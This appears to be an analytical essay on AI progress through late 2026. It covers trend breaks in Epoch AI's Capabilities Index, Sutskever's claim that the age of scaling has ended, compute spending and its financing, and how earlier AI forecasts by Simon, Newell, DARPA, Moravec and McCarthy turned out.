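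WeirdML V2 is the exception, since a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. WeirdML is a programming test, so the speed-up may not extend even to all programming. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily go undetected.

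Reasoning models are unusually well suited to mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Companies can use these automatic checks both to train models and to test them, so the measures of progress favour the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best.

The benefits did extend further. When Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. The gains were small in writing fiction and in guessing a photograph's location. On AidanBench, a test of open-ended and creative answers, o1 beat GPT-4.5, which had probably used more training compute and was known for good writing. That result is hard to explain if reasoning training helps only with checkable problems. However, most benchmarks in such comparisons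 have short, definite answers, unlike much of the work people do.

### How an index can create or hide a break

A change in the mix of benchmarks could alter the size of the break without any change in the models. Suppose reasoning doubles the rate of progress in maths and doesn't affect progress elsewhere. A simple average of benchmarks would rise 67% faster if two-thirds of them were maths, and 33% faster if one-third were. The ECI is more sophisticated than an average, but it still reduces each model to one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on the photograph-guessing test, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

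Nearly solved benchmarks cause another problem. The curve flattens near the top, so a rise from 98% to 99% implies as much extra ability as a rise from 50% to about 67%, and a few badly marked questions can greatly change the estimate. When a model gets almost everything right, the benchmark can't show how high its ability is, which could hide an acceleration. Few models do well on very hard new benchmarks at first, so the method tends to overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks. It may then overestimate the ability of the first model to succeed until later results correct the estimate.

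A later change in how Epoch AI chooses results didn't create the break, though it could favour reasoning models. In March 2026, by Aigazine's account, Epoch AI began to use each model's best result across all its settings, such as different amounts of reasoning. Reasoning models usually have more settings, and the best of four noisy results tends to be higher than a single one even if the setting makes no difference. But the December 2025 analysis came before the change, and scores from around the break have hardly moved since. Between that analysis and September 2026, GPT-4 went from 125.8 to 126.2 and o1 from 142.3 to 142.7.

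A model's score can also change without a retest, because every new result changes the joint fit. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch listed Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. By September, their scores were 162.5 and 161.7. A rise of a point or two can change the ranking of the best models, but it is too small to explain the speed-up of 2024.

### The records of late 2026

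The record stayed close to a straight line from late 2024 until the middle of 2026, when new models began to score above that line. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set a new record in pre-release tests. The newsletter's issue of 11 November 2026 put that model at 169 and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The commentator Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the index later that month. It was three points behind Fable 5.2 on a rival index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

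The last column of the table gives the value of the reasoning line that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026 to records up to June.

| Model | Release | ECI | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 154 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 159 | 158 |
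| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 174 | 168 |

Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record in mid-November was 164.5 to 174.1, and Fable 5.2 scored at the upper edge of it. A score that high would be unusual under the old trend, but not extraordinary. Scores rose from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 at a rate of about 27 points a year, nearly twice the rate since 2024. It would take several more records to show whether this is another break in the trend or a cluster of unusually good models.

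A change in the index could account for some of the rise, because the November scores and the September line come from different fits. But in early December Epoch AI still fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it had not moved the scale's reference points. The six-point gap is also several times larger than the shift in scores between June and September. Scores at the top of the scale are still the least certain. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so neither test is much use for measuring how far later models have moved ahead.

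Reasoning is also no longer the only obvious explanation for a new record. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to investment in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, calls it OpenAI's first model from Stargate, the company's data-centre programme. The publication also describes the model's design as "lightly looped", which suggests that text passes through some of the same layers more than once. If these descriptions are right, the model combines new infrastructure, a new network design and more reasoning training, and its score can't show how much each contributed.

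One way to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training and longer thinking is to test models after pretraining but before they learn to reason. Zvi noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published a series of such results for its own models, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the ECI began to improve faster but perplexity did not, that would point to post-training or longer thinking as the cause. If both began to improve faster, that would suggest that pretraining had contributed too.

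## Has an age of scaling ended?

A little over nine months before GPT-6 Astra came out, Ilya Sutskever argued that the period driven by larger training runs was over. Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, made the argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tinkered and looked for interesting results, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, though he said the dates were approximate. He thought the field had now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

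In this account, the age of scaling began with GPT-3 and with scaling laws, formulas that predict how far a model's loss will fall as compute, data and the number of weights increase. The formulas made pretraining a low-risk investment compared with open-ended research, because a company knew roughly what it would get by spending ten times as much. Companies therefore all scaled up pretraining, and the industry ended up with fewer ideas than companies.

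Sutskever's case for a new age has three premises. The data for pretraining are finite. Training is already on such a scale that another hundredfold increase would make a difference but wouldn't transform what models can do. Models also generalise much worse than people, which Sutskever considers the most fundamental problem. Three days after the interview appeared, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) called this walking back the earlier comments. The clarified claim is harder to refute, because better models alone don't count against it.

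Sutskever also has a stake in the answer. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever runs, has raised $3 billion on the promise of a different technical approach, and Sutskever calls it "squarely an 'age of research' company". Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that large companies split their compute among many projects, and that testing a new idea doesn't take the world's largest computer. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a critical commentary, guessed that SSI's secrecy might hide a lack of original ideas. OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia have the opposite interest, since both need customers and investors to believe in the value of large computers.

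In late 2024 Sutskever told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling, but within a year he was calling the same decade an age of research. Reuters' accompanying report, quoted in *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*, described delays and disappointing results at major laboratories trying to surpass GPT-4. An OpenAI co-founder had earlier suggested that "the age of easy scaling has ended" in STVP's *The future of deep learning* (2024), a recording from a Stanford entrepreneurship programme. The co-founder added that larger networks would be better but would take a lot of effort and money.

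The record of training compute also shows no change in growth rate in 2020. Compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, through most of both Sutskever's age of research and his age of scaling. His dates fit better as a history of what researchers believed they were doing, and he partly acknowledges this by describing "scaling" as a word that told people what to do.

### Is pretraining running out of text?

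Finite data could become a problem because, according to DeepMind's Chinchilla result, a network and its training text should grow in equal proportion. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore calls for a network ten times as large and ten times as much text. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text has to more than double every year, but the supply of human-written text grows more slowly.

Developers can work around this to some extent by training on the same text several times or using existing models to write more. Experiments on small models suggest that compute can partly replace data, for example when researchers train several models on the same text and average their predictions. Developers are also spending money on data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have data-related costs in the billions, including the cost of exercises for reinforcement learning.

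Google's Gemini 3, released in the same month as the interview, was an early test. The investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote in *Gemini 3 proves pretraining scaling laws intact* that it had the same number of weights as Gemini 2.5, about a trillion, but was far better. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training and saw no limits ahead. Tunguz took this as strong evidence for scaling. It is better evidence that Google improved its training methods, since the network didn't grow, although Google may have trained it for longer or on more text. Sutskever had also said of Gemini 3 that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining.

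The scaling laws still seem to work. In spring 2026 the Marin project, an open effort to train language models, published a predicted loss of 2.252 for a run of 10²³ FLOP before starting it. Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the finished model's loss was slightly lower. Predicting the loss in advance is much more convincing than fitting a curve afterwards. But the run was only about a ten-thousandth the size of GPT-6 Astra's, so it can't show what happens when good text becomes scarce.

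A scaling law can also hold perfectly while the gains disappoint people. In the small transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained, the avoidable part of the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093. If that continued at any scale, a hundredfold increase in compute would leave

100^−0.093 ≈ 0.65

of the avoidable loss, a cut of about 35%. Whether that would transform anything depends on which abilities appear as the loss falls, and the formula doesn't predict them.

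### The pause of 2025

The best evidence for Sutskever's second premise comes from the two and a half years after GPT-4. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, a rate that would make them more than 50 times larger over that period. But most leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Larger models such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth weren't clearly better than the leading ones.

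Ho similarly observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho thought better data explained this more easily than scale-dependent methods did, because those methods give larger gains only as training runs grow.

GPT-4.5 became the standard example for the claim that scaling had ended. OpenAI released it in February 2025 after a very large pretraining run, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. But GPT-4.5 set a record for non-reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It looked weak mainly because reasoning models had already overtaken it at far lower cost.

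A shortage of chips also explains much of the pause. GPT-4 trained on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for roughly three months. The newer H100 is about three times as fast, so a run 100 times larger would have needed more than 800,000 of them to finish in the same time. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips of all kinds at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead but was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

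Larger runs did resume. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that, according to Nvidia's chief executive, there were already plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next. Published estimates put Astra's training compute at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. In 2025 You had not expected a pretraining run of that size until 2027, though the figure for Astra may include later stages of training.

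Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company began using internally in February 2026, may be another case. *Over eight months of progress in two* attributed much of the model's unusually large improvement to bigger or better pretraining. It speculated, based on Anthropic's chip supply, that the training run used around 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly in line with the long-term trend in training compute. If the guess is right, the model was catching up with the trend after a pause, and later models might improve more slowly.

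### Where the extra compute went

Before September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning models then made post-training an unusually efficient way to use extra compute. Epoch AI estimated that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes one, tripling post-training raises the total from 101 to 103, or 2%, while tripling pretraining raises it to 301.

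Post-training could not remain a small share of training compute for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing up to tenfold every four months. At tenfold growth, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Tripling it from there would double total training compute. Sutskever said in November 2025, based on what people wrote on Twitter, that companies already used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

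*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, following an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, concluded that this is a problem for language models. Its reasoning was that if the two stages use equal amounts of compute, ten times as much reinforcement learning would need about ten times the total compute. The correct factor is 5.5, since pretraining would stay the same size. At the recent growth rate of training compute, that would still take slightly more than a year, whereas a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning once took four months.

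Reinforcement learning also uses compute inefficiently. A model may take thousands of steps on a problem and receive a single grade at the end. Sutskever expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through whether an attempt is going well. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Similarly, a model that abandons an approach after 1,000 steps could learn immediately not to start down that path. Sutskever thinks that anything a value function can do is possible without one, only more slowly, which would make it another algorithm whose main benefit is to save compute.

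More compute is also going into running models after training. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because of chips with better memory and faster connections, which matter more for running agents than operations per second do.

Patel asked Sutskever what companies were scaling in that case. Sutskever wasn't sure the word still applied, because moving compute from one method to another might just be a better use of resources. If scaling means enlarging pretraining, it paused in 2025 and resumed in 2026. If it means applying more compute to much the same method, companies started scaling a second method before they had finished scaling the first.

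### Do models still generalise worse than people?

Sutskever's third premise rests mostly on everyday experience with models. A programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the programmer asks it to fix that one, it brings back the first. Yet the same model does very well on difficult programming tests.

Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. Companies may narrow their models' abilities further by choosing reinforcement-learning exercises that resemble the tests they want the models to do well on.

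Sutskever accepts evolution as an explanation for why people learn faster than models in sight and movement, and thinks it may help explain how a teenager can learn to drive in ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming from far fewer examples than models need, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Sutskever infers that people have a better general way of learning, and says the company cannot discuss the details of how to reproduce it.

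Some results from 2026 weaken this premise. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for the company's previous leading model, and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Astra also helped to prove a new theorem, which takes more than practice on old problems. The theorem states that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, and the best earlier bound was 240.

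Neither result fully answers Sutskever's argument, though. Astra learned the new environments quickly only after training on far more material than any person could read, and models get more practice with checkable answers in mathematics than in any other subject. The gap between performance on tests and in ordinary work hasn't closed either. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The models' unfamiliarity with the organisation could explain some of this, but picking up an unfamiliar job is the kind of learning Sutskever has in mind.

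### Who pays for the big computers

Whether or not an age of scaling has ended, OpenAI's computing infrastructure grew between 2023 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the data centres that OpenAI rents drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Because the chips also improved, OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, by about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of around 100,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million.

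Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and noted that they still weren't buying enough to meet demand. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. Transformer reported in 2025 that OpenAI had made multi-year deals under which it could eventually spend more than $1 trillion.

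Governments funded the earlier booms on a much smaller scale. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project, Britain's Alvey programme and Europe's ESPRIT had combined budgets of about $2.5 billion over several years, or about $8 billion in today's money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Large technology companies have funded most of the current boom from their profits, but lenders are becoming more important. In November 2025, the month of Sutskever's interview, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan.

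About $34.5 billion of it is for chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards the interest and the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can have the chips sold, and Broadcom, which supplies them, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion lacks that promise and is also last in line for repayment. Investors charge 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part.

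A further $15.2 billion is for five data centres. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the space to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Broadcom and Google are therefore using their own creditworthiness to help a customer buy from them. The arrangement looked less risky by May 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. But if demand fell, both suppliers could lose sales and have to pay out at the same time.

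In a future AI winter, funding could collapse without an equally sharp fall in the compute available, at least until the chips wore out or became obsolete. If an AI company failed today, its chips and buildings would still exist, and creditors would have good reason to rent them out.

### What the spending can't show

Spending on this scale is good evidence of what companies expect, but their expectations differ and could be wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in December 2025 that some rivals were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks with their spending. Kim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Amodei had underestimated demand and that Anthropic would suffer as a result. Anthropic's compute spending has since been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

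Much of the money doesn't go towards leading models. Epoch AI estimated that the five AI developers with the most compute were using less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose what people see on Instagram. The leading developers also use a large share of their compute to answer customers' questions. A company may build a data centre because its existing models are popular, without believing that a larger model would be much better.

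Causation can also run from progress to spending. Better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for chips, so spending and progress would rise together even if every improvement had come from new ideas. The case of xAI shows how loosely the two can be connected. Its training run for Grok 4 was the largest that Epoch AI knew of as of mid-2026. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University described the run as an attempt to "brute force" a result, and the model wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

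The fall in AI share prices in the autumn of 2026 calls for the same caution. It reflected a change in what investors expected to earn and did not make any trained model less capable. A long slump could still slow progress by making it harder to borrow money for new data centres.

### Ended, continuing or never separate?

Someone who thinks the age of scaling has ended can point out that in 2024, enlarging pretraining stopped being the main source of progress. Leading models then improved for more than a year with little growth in training compute. Better methods can also replace a great deal of compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the small AI company matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000.

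The growth in compute may also become unaffordable. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers are using most of the world's AI chips, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029. Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. These are reasons to expect scaling to slow down later, but they don't show that it stopped working in 2025.

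The case that scaling continues is based on what companies did once they had the chips. After a pause that a chip shortage can largely explain, OpenAI's largest run produced a model that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, shows that the record for training compute was still growing exponentially. But the 2026 models combined larger runs with new methods and better data, which weakens the case because nobody outside the companies knows how good Astra would have been with the methods of 2024.

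Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that progress was fundamentally about compute, but that "you need an algorithm that is scalable" to absorb it. This is the reason to doubt that the two ages were ever separate. Sutskever's own examples also support this doubt. AlexNet needed two graphics cards, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Sutskever concludes that research doesn't need the largest computers, but he agreed when Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after people had tested it with more and more compute.

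Research itself now uses compute on a large scale. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or customers. And after Magic cut the cost of pretraining, it used ten times as much compute on a better model. This third view fits the history best, but it fits almost any history, so it needs to be more precise before evidence can count against it.

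Four training runs could test whether an age of scaling has ended. A company could train models with its 2024 recipe and data and with its 2026 recipe and data, each at two sizes, one 100 times larger than the other. It would publish predictions first, as Marin did, and test the models on unfamiliar work as well as on text prediction. If making the old recipe's model larger produced most of the improvement, scaling is still the main driver of progress. If the new recipe produced most of it at the small size, research is the main driver. If neither change did much without the other, the division into ages is a mistake. Large companies probably have partial versions of this comparison already, since they test new methods at several sizes before committing to a long run.

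Sutskever's prediction about a hundredfold increase will take longer to test. The largest known training run at the time of the interview used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a hundred times that is 5 × 10²⁸. If training compute grows fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, companies will reach 5 × 10²⁸ in early 2029.

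## How did earlier forecasts of the next phase turn out?

It is too early to judge Sutskever's prediction, but the target dates of many older forecasts have passed. A forecast can be wrong about the date, the method that will succeed or the consequences. Forecasters have often got one of these right and another wrong, so counting forecasts as simply right or wrong isn't very informative.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

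Herbert Simon gave the best-known forecasts in AI in a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He and Newell published the speech as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics considered valuable. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

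The forecasts rested on heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which few possibilities to examine. In extracts quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon argued that most important decisions involve vague goals and have no known procedure for finding the answer, so people rely on heuristics. Simon, Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw had written a program that found proofs in this way, though Simon warned that there were still very few successful examples.

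The mathematician Richard Bellman mocked the speech in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* and advised would-be prophets never to make negative predictions. According to Garvey, Simon and Newell replied that they wanted intellectual leaders to prepare for developments they thought were only a decade away.

The forecast of a computer chess champion came true in 1997, thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In *Re*, a message to a mailing list, Crocker (1997) objected that IBM had tuned the machine to beat one man and that it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds for the real title. The objection makes little difference to the date, since a program running on an ordinary computer beat the reigning champion in 2006.

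The sceptics also had a mixed record. In 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Standpoint recounts that he won comfortably in 1978, though the program's strength surprised him. But he had also said that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction.

It is harder to say whether Deep Blue won by the method Simon and Newell had in mind. Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, gave both answers in one article. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan put the victory down to brute calculation. Simon and Toshinori Munakata credited chess knowledge. Deep Blue had doubled its speed since losing to Kasparov in 1996. After pruning, it had about four or five moves to consider at each turn, so the extra speed let it look only

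log 2 / log 4.5 ≈ 0.46

of one player's move further ahead. Yet grandmasters saw a striking improvement in its play. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of this came from a larger store of openings, better evaluation of positions, and an ability to value pieces differently in different kinds of position.

Their argument explains one year's improvement but not how Deep Blue became good enough to challenge Kasparov. By their figures, Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes, whereas a person almost certainly never examines more than 1,000. Heuristics were supposed to make such a large search unnecessary. The chess programmer Hans Berliner, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, also thought that Deep Blue did not play in the style of cognitive psychology. Simon and Newell deserve some credit because they were among several people who independently invented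 alpha-beta pruning, which Deep Blue used.

The date when a computer first proved an important theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, but people had designed the argument. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list message from 1997, offered a better candidate, the Robbins problem, which software at Argonne National Laboratory had solved in 1996. Mathematicians had failed to solve this algebra problem for 60 years. The program found the proof itself, but the result mattered mainly to logicians.

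There is no such doubt about the results of 2026. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, and guided the approach at first but fell behind Claude towards the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

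The second prediction therefore came true 59 years late, or 29 if the Robbins problem counts. The method was partly as expected. Simon had told his audience that a simple algorithm could check a proof but that finding one took something like intuition. In the Riemann case, a program following fixed logical rules checked the proof. But a neural network trained on vast amounts of text found it, and nobody had written the network's rules of thumb.

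The other two predictions are harder to score. Simon and Newell did not say which critics would judge the music. The prediction about psychology failed, but it depended on psychologists' choices as well as on what computers could do. Gigerenzer and Goldstein remark that for almost anyone but Simon, it was a bold claim that programs simulating thought were psychological theories at all.

Simon never conceded much. He called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), and said he would make them again. Berliner recalled him arguing that such predictions motivate a field to pursue important goals. They may well do so, but a forecast that attracts talent and money can still be useless to someone deciding what to build next year.

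### Any work that people can do

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a person can do. Muehlhauser (2016), in an Open Philanthropy Project study of old AI forecasts, points out that people usually quote this without its context. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as work on rough ground, face-to-face service and some unusual kinds of problem-solving. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

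The context changes Simon's forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage determines who does a job, not who is able to do it. A surgeon who types faster than a secretary may still leave the typing to the secretary. Simon's technical claim was that machines would be able to do every job by 1980, and it was wrong by decades.

Simon's forecast about employment was also partly wrong. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Simon expected the workforce to include more "mahouts [elephant drivers] and wheelbarrow pushers" and fewer scientists and executives. He was right that physical work in untidy surroundings would be hard to automate, but rich countries went on to employ more scientists and managers, who used computers to get more done.

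### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 relied largely on better hardware, whereas Simon's forecasts had relied on a method. DARPA planned to spend a billion dollars over ten years. According to Communications of the ACM, it assumed that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. It therefore funded faster chips and massively parallel computers as well as military applications, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case.

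Some leading researchers doubted the assumption at the time. Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 Fortune article in which Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank argued that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical only because computers were cheaper. They thought significant advances would need new ideas.

Computers did improve enormously, but most of the projects disappointed, partly because of budget cuts. The bigger problem was that expert systems gained little from the extra speed. On a machine a thousand times faster, XCON would have produced the same configuration sooner, but an engineer would still have had to interview a specialist and write each new rule to add knowledge about DEC's computers.

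Speech recognition made good progress under the initiative and could make use of faster computers. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes Sphinx II, a program Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, which learned to recognise words from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. A faster computer could process more recordings and compare more possible interpretations of each sound, so the program gained knowledge without anyone writing rules.

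OpenAI's bet on GPT-3 resembled DARPA's, since it also took an existing method and gave it far more computing power. But GPT-3's method could turn computing power and text into knowledge, whereas expert systems depended on hours of interviews with human experts. OpenAI also had better evidence for its bet, in the form of scaling laws that related a language model's performance to the computing power used to train it. DARPA had no comparable evidence for expert systems.

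DARPA would probably have failed with neural networks in 1983 as well, because there was no web to supply the training data and ten years of faster chips would not have provided nearly enough computing power. Hardware trends can be used to predict when a given amount of computation will become affordable. A forecast about AI also requires evidence that a known method keeps improving with more computation and that its other inputs will be available.

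### Moravec's and Vinge's dates

The roboticist Hans Moravec made some of the most explicit forecasts from hardware. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system. At the time, a million dollars could buy about 1,000 small computers, each nearly as powerful as a standard laboratory machine. Moravec expected prices to fall 100-fold in five years and another tenfold in the next five. In ten years, a million dollars would therefore buy the equivalent of

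1,000 × 100 × 10 = 1,000,000

machines, enough to put human equivalence within reach by the late 1980s.

Both halves of the calculation were too optimistic. By Moravec's later account, computer performance doubled every 18 months in the 1980s, a rate of about 100-fold in ten years rather than 1,000-fold. He also raised his estimate of the brain's power, from the equivalent of about 10¹² computer instructions a second in 1976 to 10¹⁴ in 1998. Together the two errors amount to a factor of 1,000, or another 15 years of progress at the 1980s rate.

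Moravec's 1998 estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec predicted that computers this powerful would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

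The forecast was close for speed. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a gaming card that went on sale for $999 in 2025, does about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations a second, and more at the lower precision that suits neural networks. These operations are not quite the same as the instructions Moravec counted, but the agreement is impressive for a forecast made 27 years earlier. The forecast for memory was much worse. Moravec thought a humanlike machine would need 100 terabytes, about 6,000 times as much as the card's 16 gigabytes.

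The date when hardware matched the brain was also a poor predictor of when human-level AI would arrive. At Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, a brain would perform about 10²³ operations in thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds). GPT-3's training run used three times as many in 2020, and the model fell far short of human-level intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's used nearly 10,000 times as many. This comparison goes beyond what Moravec claimed, because his figure was for running an efficient finished program, not for training one. But it shows how far off a forecast can be when it ignores how efficiently the machine learns.

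Moravec also underestimated how much people would spend on AI. He thought it would have to wait for cheap machines, because nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million. Such spending can make sense because the results of training can be copied many times, as Moravec's own article described. He expected large computers at the factory to learn from huge sets of examples, and the manufacturer to copy the results into many smaller robots.

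Moravec was a better judge of methods. In an online discussion (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he said Simon, Newell and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" by trying to capture only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued most intelligence is unconscious and requires enormous amounts of calculation and accumulated knowledge. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether, in that case, it would be best to give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest.

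McCarthy had put much more weight on ideas. In 1977, according to Muehlhauser, he said AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and guessed it would take five to 500 years. That range probably reflected his uncertainty honestly, but it was so wide that it was almost useless for planning.

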